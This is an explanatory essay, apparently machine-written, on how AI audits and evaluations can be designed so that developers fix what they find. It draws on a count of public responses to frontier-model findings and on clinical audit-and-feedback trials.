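# How to design AI audits so that developers fix what they find

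## What an AI audit is meant to change, and how often it does

An AI audit assesses an AI system, or its developer's practices, against stated expectations to make someone answerable for the result. Auditors have examined hiring software, welfare algorithms, facial recognition and, more recently, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers have begun to require audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the law (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Companies are also doing more of this work by choice. Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test an AI model is safe* (2026), while doubts persisted about the evaluators' independence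 and the state of the science.

### The basic terms

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) sets two main conditions for calling something an audit. The assessors must be separate from the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company. They must also compare a specific system with explicit expectations, with the aim of holding someone accountable. A paper that measures bias without a named target or an intended consequence does not qualify.

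An evaluation report is looser than an audit. It is a published or private account of tests on a model, and it may contain no expectations or requests for changes. Much of what outsiders know about the largest models comes from evaluation reports, so both matter here.

In an invented example, an evaluator asks a company's chatbot for help writing fraudulent bank emails. The chatbot refuses 98 of 100 requests in English but only 55 of 100 in Welsh. This gap is a finding, one specific problem that an audit or evaluation reports. The evaluator might then make a recommendation, for example, that the company should extend its safeguards to Welsh and refuse 95 of 100 such requests in Welsh by 1 March. Remediation is a change that removes or reduces the problem. The company could retrain the model, add a filter, restrict who can use the chatbot, or test its safeguards in other languages as well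 as English.

Not everyone who commissions an AI audit wants it to lead to fixes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that audits should improve safety and also give investors, customers and insurers grounds for confidence in a developer's claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) puts more weight on confidence, describing outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims, guard against blind spots and increase transparency. An audit that describes a flaw accurately can serve a customer well even if the developer never fixes it. *Audit Cards* (2025), by contrast, counts more responsive development among the purposes of an audit, and adds that audits can achieve this only if their results feed into decisions.

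### Who audits AI, and with what power

Most testing of the largest models happens inside the companies that build them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the documents developers publish about a model's behaviour and risks) and classed 68% of the evaluations as internal. Company teams have the best access and the most direct way to get problems fixed, but they answer to the people whose work they are judging. Birhane and colleagues note that internal auditors may struggle to persuade colleagues to act, and may face retaliation or censorship. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule.

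A company can also make an agreement with an outside auditor, either a consultancy or a specialist evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research. The auditor's power comes mostly from that agreement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The company may also control what the public hears. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed pre-release testing and found one arrangement in which evaluators could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and another in which the company wrote its own summary of their key findings.

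The case of HireVue, a recruitment-software company, shows that hiring an auditor can achieve little. The company hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its assessments of graduates and other early-career applicants. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue determined what the audit would cover and how much impact it would have. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

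Two developers have recently offered outside evaluators more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. OpenAI made a similar pledge and signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the arrangement but judged it weaker than the pledge. Better access should produce better findings, but Krywko's account of the Anthropic plan doesn't mention any power for evaluators to order a fix.

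Government bodies differ considerably in what they can compel. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety issues that developers then addressed. These institutes mainly provide information, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe the systems are. A regulator can also penalize companies. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

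Academics usually have no formal power over a developer. They may not even have permission to study its systems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* warned that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, which exposed researchers to account bans or legal action. Even so, Birhane and colleagues credit *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial facial-analysis systems, with meaningful improvements to deployed products, and another audit led to the withdrawal of a widely used image dataset. But their review of 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 found that the effects were often unclear.

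Journalists and campaigners have no more formal power than academics, yet Birhane and colleagues judged journalism the most effective field they examined. It worked largely through other people's authority. Reporting on Facebook helped bring about a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required the company to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction that stopped welfare cuts set by an algorithm. These cases suggest that auditors without formal power need to get their findings to someone who has it. But Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations as their examples, so the cases are better evidence of what an audit can achieve than of how often audits achieve it.

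### From a finding to a checked fix

For the Welsh finding to make the chatbot safer, someone has to report it to people who can change the chatbot. Those people have to understand what is wrong, accept that it needs fixing, and act on it. Someone then has to check that the change worked by running the test again with new requests. A process can follow all of its own rules and still stop at any of these steps.

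If the rule is that the company must commission a test every year, the company has complied once the evaluator has run the test, even if the Welsh result sits in an annex that the safeguards team never receives. Results can also go unused because they arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) states that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release, when there is little time to act on a result.

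If the rule instead requires publication, the company can publish the figure of 55 refusals in 100 without saying whether it considers that acceptable, so readers can't tell whether the result is a problem. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in June 2025, made this complaint about reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies' models often did well on tests of dangerous capabilities, but the companies usually did not explain why they thought such results indicated safety.

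A duty to respond is only slightly harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. The company can reply that few of its users speak Welsh and that it considers the risk low, and the reply alone won't show whether that is a reasonable judgement or an excuse. Or the company can agree with the evaluator and then do nothing. In *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*, the Center for American Progress checked what had happened six months after it made recommendations on responsible deployment. It reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none had made the changes it asked for. The companies had no obligation to accept a think tank's recommendations, and a review of public policies would miss purely internal changes.

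The last link is easy to skip because by then everyone feels the work is over. The company adds a Welsh filter and marks the finding as resolved, but the filter may block the 100 requests the evaluator used and let through slightly different ones. Even a good fix can stop working, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

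All these cases are examples of documentation without remediation, in which the finding is on record and the process has met its requirements, but no change has removed or reduced the problem. If a company has made a change that nobody has tested, an outsider cannot tell whether the case counts. The documentation may even do harm if it reassures people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cautions that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

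Part of the trouble may lie in how people describe auditing. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes accountability as a sequence in which a forum, such as a regulator or a group of affected users, asks for an explanation, discusses the answer, passes judgement and imposes a sanction if one is due. The sequence ends with an update to the AI, a step that Kun observes is usually left out of discussions of accountability. Kun compares this sequence with a seven-stage description of AI auditing by Ojewale and colleagues, which runs from the discovery of harms to communication and advocacy and has no stage for changing the system. Kun's own sequence does not include testing whether the update worked.

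### The Belfer Center study

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, is the broadest attempt to count what findings about frontier AI lead to. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

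Most of those findings gave developers nothing specific to fix, or nothing that the researchers could trace, so Casper and colleagues narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might pose a credible safety hazard. They took the standard for a hazard from the developers' own published safety frameworks, which set out the risks the companies regard as serious, so a company would find it awkward to dismiss the standard as one invented by outsiders.

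Of the adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had fixed in advance. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate mitigation by the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the mitigation publicly and explicitly attributed it. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%).

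Policymakers did little more with the findings. Casper and colleagues documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one of those 40 involved binding action.

The study counts only public mitigations that credit the evaluator, so its main result does not show that developers ignore 86% of serious findings. A company can fix a problem without announcing it, and may have good reason to, because a detailed description of a new safeguard can help people get around it. It may also announce the fix without crediting the evaluator, or remove the flaw while training its next model. The study would count none of these, nor would it count a public explanation of why the company disagreed with a finding.

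The count also depends on which reports were collected. If an evaluator reports a problem privately and the developer fixes it before publication, the finding may never enter a collection of published reports, which makes developers look less responsive than they are. Redaction makes them look more responsive by keeping out findings that a company would rather not discuss. Reports from August 2026 came out less than four months before the study, which is not long for a difficult fix. Classifying responses as "specific" and "proportionate" required judgment. Casper is also a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for much stronger outside scrutiny. This doesn't justify rejecting the count, but it is a reason for other researchers to repeat the coding.

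Counting public responses can also overstate the number of effective fixes, because the 25 documented responses are announcements of mitigations, and a mitigation can fail. Let *p* be the share of those 25 that worked, and *q* the share of the other 154 findings that developers fixed without a qualifying public response. The number of findings with an effective fix is then 25*p* + 154*q*. Suppose *p* is 0.8. If *q* is 0.1, developers effectively fixed about 35 of the 179 problems, or 20%. If *q* is 0.5, they fixed 97, or 54%. These values are hypothetical, and we can't determine from the study's counts which result is closer to the truth.

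The study does show a narrower problem, which is that a customer, regulator or member of the public looking for a specific, attributed fix would not find one for about six in every seven significant findings. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify. They argue that formal mechanisms for response and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs and transportation, could make responses more consistent. This is plausible, but the study only counted past responses and did not test whether such mechanisms would help.

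### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem under the name "audit and feedback". Someone measures clinicians' practice over a period, such as the share of a clinic's diabetic patients who had an eye examination that year, and gives the clinicians the results to help them improve. Researchers have run about 300 randomised trials of this method. In the simplest design, they randomly choose which clinics receive feedback, then measure practice in the clinics that received it and those that did not. Measuring practice directly lets them detect improvements that nobody announced, and the comparison group shows how much would have changed anyway. Neither is possible with the Belfer Center count. Some trials also compare one form of feedback with another, which is close to the choice an AI auditor faces when deciding how to report a finding. Clinics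 are very different from AI companies, but in both cases skilled people receive an unwelcome measurement of their own work and have to decide whether to act on it.

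## What clinical trials show about feedback, and how far it applies to AI developers

Clinicians who receive feedback on their practice usually improve, though often only a little. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, March 2025) combined the results of 292 randomised trials with 678 arms (groups of participants who all receive the same treatment). It is the latest in a series of reviews from Cochrane, which publishes summaries of medical evidence. The review is now dated June 2026, but the trials, figures and conclusions in its summary have not changed, and the evidence still ends in June 2020. The reviewers searched again in February 2022 and listed the trials they found as awaiting classification.

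Physicians received the feedback in 81% of the trials, and it was most often about prescribing or ordering tests. Feedback was rarely the only intervention, and more than half of the arms also included education, while 15% included reminders.

*Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes one such package, tested in 25 hospitals serving rural areas of China. Doctors received guidelines and training on antibiotics, and the children's carers received brief education. At monthly meetings, colleagues reviewed each doctor's prescribing and asked the heaviest 10% of prescribers why they had not followed the guidelines. Within six months, antibiotic prescribing for children with upper respiratory infections fell from 82% to 40%, compared with a fall from 75% to 70% in hospitals that carried on as usual. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers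 estimated that the package reduced prescribing by 29 percentage points. Few trials find such a large effect, and this one can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the training.

### How large the effect is

Cochrane's reviewers measured the effect in two ways. The simpler is the risk difference, which is the share of cases handled correctly in the feedback group minus the share in the control group. If doctors in the feedback group prescribed correctly 66% of the time and those in the control group 60%, the risk difference is 6 percentage points.

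The reviewers had 558 such outcomes, from 177 trials that compared audit and feedback with a control group. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points, with an interquartile range of 0.0 to 8.6. About a quarter of the outcomes showed no gain or a loss, and another quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more. The weighted mean gain was higher, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

The two averages differ partly because the results are lopsided. If five trials found gains of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 20 points, the median would be 3, but the 20-point gain would pull the mean up to 6. The real results have a similar shape, with the upper quartile much further from the median than the lower quartile is.

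The median and the mean also weight outcomes differently. The median gives every outcome the same weight, so a small trial that measured ten practices counts ten times. For the mean, the reviewers allowed for several outcomes coming from one trial and gave more weight to trials with a larger effective sample size. When researchers randomise whole clinics, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of patients, because patients of the same clinic tend to receive similar care. It equals *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of patients, *m* is the number in each clinic, and *ρ* is the correlation between patients of the same clinic. A trial with 1,000 patients in ten equal clinics and a correlation of 0.05 has an effective sample size of about 168.

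Someone planning a single audit should probably expect an effect closer to the median. The mean is more useful to a health service that runs hundreds of audits and cares about their total effect, because a few large successes can make up for many disappointing results.

The second measure is the odds ratio. The odds of good practice are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, so a clinic that follows a guideline in 20 of every 100 cases has odds of 20/80, or 0.25. Cochrane's odds ratio was 1.47 (1.31 to 1.64), which means that feedback multiplied the odds by 1.47. This clinic's odds would rise to about 0.37, which corresponds to following the guideline in 27% of cases (0.37/1.37).

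The same odds ratio takes a clinic from 50% to about 60%, or from 90% to about 93%. The gain from 90% to 93% cuts failures by almost a third, from 10 in 100 to 7, while failures at the clinic that started at 20% fall by less than a tenth. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because 1.47 is an average over trials with very different starting points, and the reviewers found larger effects where initial performance was lower.

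Cochrane's reviewers rated the certainty of both estimates as moderate, which means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. They judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

Even a precise average effect is little help in predicting what the next audit will achieve. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six trials of feedback that aimed to reduce unnecessary care. The odds ratio was 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00), where a figure below 1 means clinicians provided less unnecessary care. But the prediction interval, which estimates where the effect would fall in a similar new setting, ran from 0.48 to 1.40. Feedback in a new group of clinics could plausibly do anything from halving the odds of unnecessary care to raising them by 40%.

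The main figures also measure what clinicians did rather than whether patients got healthier. The previous edition of the Cochrane review, *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues, 2012), covered patients' health as well. Six trials that recorded it as a yes-or-no outcome showed a median change of −0.4 percentage points, which is effectively zero. Five trials that used a continuous measure, such as a test reading, showed a median improvement of 17%. The reviewers had low confidence in both results. Similarly, an AI developer could adopt a safeguard that an auditor recommended without reducing the number of people harmed.

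### Which features go with larger effects

With effects this uneven, it would help to know what the successful trials had in common. The reviewers looked for patterns with meta-regression, a statistical method that treats each trial as one data point and asks whether trials with a certain feature tended to find larger effects. In simplified form, they fitted an equation like this one:

effect = *a* + *b* × (baseline performance) + *c* × (number of co-interventions) + *d* × (feature)

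Baseline performance is how well the recipients were doing before the feedback. Co-interventions are the other measures in the package, such as training. The feature variable is 1 if the trial had the feature and 0 if it didn't. If the feature is a local champion, for example, *d* estimates how much larger the effect was in trials with one than in trials without, after adjusting for baseline performance and co-interventions.

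The weakness of this method is that nobody assigned the features at random. Each trial randomly assigns clinics to receive feedback or not, so the comparison within it is fair. But the researchers chose whether to use a champion, possibly for reasons connected to the result. Perhaps only well-run hospitals could spare a respected doctor for the job, and those hospitals would have improved more anyway. Bias can also hide a feature's benefit. Foy, Eccles and colleagues (2005), in *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?*, pointed out that researchers may choose elaborate packages for the problems that look hardest to solve. Such packages could then seem no better than plain feedback even if they work much better on the same problem. The equation can adjust for baseline performance, but not for every difference between trials.

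A pattern across trials may also fail to hold within any single trial. For example, feedback had larger effects in trials where average performance was low, but the worst clinics in each trial may not have improved the most.

The table compares the associations in the current review with those from 2012. "Not tested" means the reviewers did not include the feature in that meta-regression.

| Feature | Current review | 2012 review |
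|---|---|---|
| Low baseline performance | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Data on the individual recipient, not the team | Larger effect | Not tested |
| Comparison with top peers or a benchmark | Larger effect | Not tested |
| Local champion who already knows the recipient | Larger effect | Not tested in this form; larger effect when a supervisor or colleague gave the feedback |
| Interactive delivery, not only a lecture or a document | Larger effect | Not tested in this form; larger effect when feedback was both verbal and written |
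| Facilitation, meaning help with understanding and using the feedback | Larger effect | Not tested |
| Action plan | Larger effect | Larger effect when combined with an explicit target |
| Number of indicators measured | No significant association | Not tested |
| Comparison with the average of all peers | No significant association | Not tested |
| Action plan written jointly with recipients | No significant association | Not tested |
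| Repeated delivery | Smaller effect | Larger effect |

A finding of "no significant association" doesn't rule out an effect. If recipients helped write the action plan in only a few trials, the reviewers could easily have missed a real benefit.

Two design choices have better support than the rest of the table, because some trials randomly assigned recipients to different forms of feedback and compared the results. According to Cochrane, these trials favour showing recipients how their peers perform over giving no comparison. They also favour helping recipients pick out the most important problems and act on them.

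### What held up since 2012, and what did not

The 2012 review covered 140 trials and found a median gain of 4.3 percentage points (interquartile range 0.5 to 16). The current review found 2.7, but the reviewers had changed their methods, so the fall doesn't show that feedback has become less effective. In 2012 they used only the main outcome of each trial and left out trials at high risk of bias, while in the current review they included every practice that a trial targeted. Ivers and Foy report that effects have grown slightly over the past decade.

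The finding about low baseline performance has held, which makes sense because a clinic that already does the right thing 97% of the time has little room to improve. The findings about advice from a respected colleague and the use of more than one channel of communication have also partly held, although the categories have changed. A supervisor who delivers feedback is not quite the same as a local champion, and a written report followed by a phone call is not necessarily interactive.

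Trials that gave feedback more than once had larger effects in the 2012 review but smaller effects in the current one, contrary to the reviewers' expectations. Both results come from meta-regression, so neither shows that repetition helps or harms. The smaller effects might arise because researchers repeat feedback where they expect resistance, or because recipients stop opening a report that arrives every month.

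The 2012 review favoured feedback with both an explicit target and an action plan, while the current meta-regression covers action plans but not targets. A benchmark is related to a target, but it only shows how well someone could perform, whereas a target also commits them to reaching a set level by a set date.

The earlier evidence for targets was weak in any case. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* (Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed the trials from the 2012 review. The estimated effect was 23 percentage points for feedback with both a target and an action plan, 17 for feedback with only a plan, and 18 for feedback with neither, but the first figure came from only four comparisons. By these estimates, an action plan alone added nothing, whereas the current review does find a benefit. The apparent advantage of combining verbal and written feedback also disappeared when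 the 2014 analysis included trials at high risk of bias. Auditors should be wary of conclusions that depend so much on which trials are included.

The 2014 paper's main result was that researchers were learning very little from new trials. Ivers and colleagues added the trials one at a time, in order of publication, and recalculated the median effect each time. It had settled by 2003, after 30 trials, and the next 32 barely changed it. Those later trials also added little knowledge about how to design feedback, because few of them tested the more promising designs. A supervisor or respected colleague delivered the feedback in only six of the 32, and none combined explicit goals with an action plan. The researchers questioned whether it was still ethical to spend money on comparing feedback with no feedback in common settings, when the open question was how to make feedback work better.

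AI auditing could repeat this mistake. If each evaluator uses whatever format it prefers, a hundred more evaluation reports would provide little evidence about which format leads to fixes.

### Why feedback sometimes makes performance worse

Much of the thinking behind audit and feedback comes from control theory in psychology, which holds that people regulate their behaviour by comparing their performance with a standard and trying to close any gap. According to Ivers and Foy, applying this theory to medicine assumes that someone can measure the relevant aspects of care accurately and quickly, and that professionals who learn of a gap will want to close it.

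In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 measured effects of feedback from studies of many kinds of task. On average, feedback raised performance by a moderate 0.41 standard deviations, but it lowered performance in more than a third of cases (38%, according to the textbook *Performance Management*). Chance variation between small studies could not explain this result. Bad news could not explain it either, since feedback about failure and feedback about success had similar effects on average.

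Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, feedback intervention theory, is that the effect of feedback depends on which of three levels it directs people's attention to. At the lowest level, people think about the details of the task and how to do it. At the middle level, they think about the task as a whole and how hard to work at it. At the highest level, they think about themselves, for instance about their competence or what a poor result will do to their reputation. People who are busy protecting their self-image have less attention left for the work, and Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback became less effective as it moved attention from the task towards the self.

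This suggests that auditors should describe the problem as specifically as possible, without softening it. An engineer who reads that a filter misses requests written in informal Welsh knows where to start. If the report says that the safeguards team has been careless, the same engineer may draft a defence instead. The theory was preliminary in 1996, and it was tested by comparing studies with one another, which has the same weakness as Cochrane's meta-regression. The 38% should not be read as a forecast for AI audits either, because most professional audits are very different from the tasks in those studies.

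Ivers and Foy list three common defensive reactions among clinicians: that "my patients are different", that the data are inadequate, and that the clinician doesn't know how to do better. A developer could easily react in the same ways, saying that its customers don't use the model that way, that the evaluator's prompts were unrealistic, or that nobody knows how to fix the problem without making the model refuse harmless requests. Ivers and Foy add that distrust of the data is sometimes justified, so an auditor should check these replies before dismissing them as excuses.

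A newer theory, *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)*, deals specifically with health care. It grew out of interviews and other qualitative research on audits, and contains 42 high-confidence hypotheses. Ivers and Foy summarise its main ideas: professionals and organisations have limited capacity to deal with feedback, their beliefs about good care shape how they respond, and feedback works best when it directly supports the behaviour it asks for. The theory also covers cases in which feedback appears to succeed but fails in practice. People may manipulate the data to appear to meet a target, or neglect important work that nobody measures. One study that Ivers and Foy cite found that endoscopists gamed their results after receiving feedback.

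### How far the clinical evidence applies to AI developers

None of the 292 trials involved an AI developer. Whether their results apply to one depends on why feedback works in clinics and whether the same reasons hold inside an AI company.

Feedback works partly because it gives clinicians information they didn't have. The 2012 review notes that clinicians are poor at assessing their own performance, so a doctor may believe that most of their diabetic patients have had an eye examination when half haven't. AI developers often know more about how their systems perform, because their own teams do most of the testing. If a company has tested its chatbot in Welsh, seen the 55 refusals in 100 and launched anyway, an auditor who reports the same figure tells it nothing new. If nobody at the company thought to test in Welsh, the report may work much as feedback does in a clinic. Feedback alone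 should therefore be most likely to work on problems that a developer has missed. A company that has already decided to accept a problem needs another reason to fix it, such as a deadline or a customer who objects.

Fixing an AI system also differs from improving a doctor's prescribing. A doctor makes the same kind of prescribing decision hundreds of times a year, and feedback shifts the share of decisions that go well. The Welsh chatbot's refusal rate depends on a model and filters that the company controls centrally. One engineering change could raise it from 55% to 95% at once, and if nobody makes the change, it may not move at all. Applying Cochrane's odds ratio of 1.47 to the chatbot would give a new refusal rate of about 64%, but that figure means very little. Auditors need to know how often a finding leads to a working fix, which the clinical trials did not measure.

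For the same reason, a median gain of 2.7 points doesn't show that feedback is too weak to be worthwhile in AI. Changing a habit that thousands of people repeat every day is hard. A single repair may be easier once someone with authority has agreed to it, or much harder if it means delaying a release or retraining a model.

Developers have some repeated practices that resemble clinical ones. Before each release, a company decides whether to wait for safety test results. Its staff reply to reports from outside researchers and choose which languages to cover when they test a new safeguard. An auditor could measure any of these practices over six months, for instance as the share of serious reports that received a reply within 30 days, and give the result to the people responsible. The clinical evidence applies most directly to audits of this kind, but most evaluations of frontier AI measure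 a model's behaviour instead.

The most serious difference between clinicians and AI developers is probably motive. Clinicians are also short of time and money, and some health systems pay them according to their results, but a doctor and an auditor looking at missed eye examinations generally agree that patients should have them. A developer's engineers may want the chatbot fixed as much as the evaluator does, while the company also has to consider a launch date, a competitor and a limited budget. HireVue, the recruitment-software company, announced changes only after an outside complaint. Ivers and Foy describe audit and feedback as relying on implicit motives for improvement rather than explicit incentives. The trials therefore provide plenty of evidence about how to help willing people improve, but very little about how to persuade an unwilling company.

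This creates a problem for AI audits meant to hold developers to account. *Opportunities to improve the impact of two national clinical audit programmes* quotes a CP-FIT hypothesis that recipients respond better to feedback they feel they own than to feedback they feel is imposed on them. A mandatory audit is imposed by definition. It may also direct attention to reputation and blame, which Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts will make feedback less effective. But a purely supportive audit depends on goodwill, which a company may lack when a fix is expensive. A possible compromise is to require developers to respond while keeping the feedback specific and practical, so that engineers can use it and their managers can't ignore it. That seems sensible, but the trials in the Cochrane review were not designed to test it.

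Finally, a doctor who reads feedback can often act on it the same afternoon, but an AI developer is an organisation. The person who receives an evaluator's report may have to convince a product manager, who needs engineers from another team, who need approval to change the model. Ivers and Foy acknowledge that researchers know much less about how feedback moves through an organisation than about how individuals react to it. The medical evidence is therefore least informative about the stage where many AI findings may get lost.

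These differences affect some features in the table more than others. Action plans and help with prioritising should carry over well. Even a willing engineering team has limited time and needs to know what to change first, and a precise request makes it harder for an unwilling company to claim that it didn't understand. Facilitation should also help where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, but a workshop on Welsh-language safeguards won't remove the pressure of a launch date. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (2026), another Cochrane review, concluded that strategies tailored to the recipients' obstacles probably improve professional practice slightly. An auditor could start by asking the company what has kept it from fixing the problem.

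Comparing a developer's results with a benchmark should also work in AI audits, if the company accepts the benchmark as fair. Comparing them with those of top peers is less certain to work, because a health service can rank hundreds of clinics on the same measure, but there are only a few frontier developers, and their products and tests differ. A company might also respond to a rival's better score by improving only the part of its system that the test covers. Such gaming could be worse in AI than in medicine, since a developer can train a model on questions very similar to the auditor's.

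The finding about individual data doesn't apply directly to AI developers. In a clinic, such data show a doctor their own prescribing, but few flaws in a large model are the work of one person, and naming an engineer would invite the defensiveness that feedback intervention theory predicts. The nearest equivalent is probably a finding about one safeguard in one product, sent to the team that maintains it. Individual data may help because nobody can assume that the problem belongs to someone else. If so, feedback to a team might work for the same reason, though this explanation is a guess. Foy and colleagues suggested in 2005 that group feedback might even work better in some cases, by creating peer pressure and agreement on what to do.

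A local champion is likely to be less independent than an outside auditor, because the person engineers trust most is usually a colleague. This mattered little in the clinical trials, which mostly measured whether practice improved, not whether the public could believe the result. An AI audit often has to improve practice and also produce results the public can believe.

Feedback can produce the largest average gain where baseline performance is low, but a low baseline is a poor way to choose which AI problems deserve attention. A model that refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with a dangerous weapon has an excellent baseline, yet the one request it doesn't refuse could matter more than a thousand badly handled refunds. The smaller effects of repeated feedback are also no reason to avoid retesting a model, because researchers in the trials repeated feedback mainly to change behaviour, whereas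 an AI auditor may repeat a test to find out whether a fix works.

Feedback won't fix some problems, however well the auditor presents them. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, where a package of feedback, educational visits and computerised support reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%. The same approach had no effect on diabetes control, which depends on patients as well as doctors. Similarly, a developer can add a Welsh filter by itself, but it can't control how customers use a model once they have downloaded its weights, and it may not know how to make any model resist every attempt to manipulate it. If an auditor reports such a problem in the same way as the missing filter, the company may reasonably reply that it has no fix. It may then be more useful for the auditor to ask the company to restrict access to the model, or to hold back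 the feature until a fix exists.

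## Choosing what to measure and what counts as good enough

Before testing anything, an auditor has to decide which problem to measure, at what level, what to compare the result with, and what target the developer should reach and by when. The clinical trials give some help with the first three choices, but very little with the target.

### Picking a problem with room to improve

Cochrane's reviewers advise auditing important measures on which professionals have a lot of room to improve. An auditor who looks only at percentages can misjudge where an AI system has that room. Suppose the chatbot in our example receives 1,000 requests a month for fraudulent emails in Welsh and 200,000 in English. It refuses 55% of the Welsh requests and writes 450 fraudulent emails. It refuses 98% of the English requests but still writes 4,000.

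A rough estimate of what a fix is worth is:

harm avoided = number of requests × fall in the failure rate × harm per failure

Raising the Welsh refusal rate to 95% would prevent 400 emails a month, while raising the English rate from 98% to 98.5% would prevent 1,000. It might still be better to ask for the Welsh fix first if it takes a week and the English one takes six months of research. The harm per failure can also change the order. An outside auditor may have to guess some of these figures, but the developer can correct the guesses if the auditor states them.

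Without an exercise like this, auditors may keep measuring the same things. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, 50 of which dealt mainly with discrimination or with distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets. The audits offered little on Twitter, TikTok or LinkedIn, although all three run influential algorithms.

### Measuring where one team can act

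In clinics, feedback on a doctor's own practice was associated with larger effects than feedback on a whole team's practice. The Welsh figure of 55 in 100 is more like team feedback, because a chatbot may have a filter that screens requests and a model trained to refuse some of them, with different staff working on each. Staff who see the figure can each assume that someone else will deal with it.

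The auditor can get a more useful result by sending the same 100 requests to each part separately. Suppose the filter alone catches 85 of the English requests but only 10 of the Welsh ones, while the model alone refuses 90 in English and 50 in Welsh. Both parts do worse in Welsh, but the filter's drop is much larger, and the people who maintain it now have a result that measures their part alone. This test requires access to the separate parts, which outside auditors often lack, but they can ask the developer to run it and report the results.

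An auditor should use results for the parts of a system to direct repairs, and the result for the whole system to judge whether it is good enough, because improving one part doesn't guarantee a better system. Dwork and Ilvento showed that fairness guarantees for the parts of a system need not hold for the whole, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. An audit that covers only one part can also make the system look better than it is. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audits of software that US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA samples. The software's output depends heavily on choices by the laboratory's analyst, such as an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The auditing standard provided for tests of this wider process, but the audits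 mostly measured the software.

### Choosing a comparator

Three randomised trials show how clinicians respond when they can compare their results with other people's.

Kiefe, Allison and colleagues (2001), in *Improving Quality Improvement Using Achievable Benchmarks for Physician Feedback*, tested a benchmark based on the best performers. They gave 70 doctors in Alabama feedback on their care of patients with diabetes, and also showed the benchmark to a randomly chosen group of them. In that group, the share of patients who received a flu vaccine rose from 40% to 58%, compared with 40% to 46% in the other group. Because both groups received feedback, the difference is good evidence that the benchmark itself helped.

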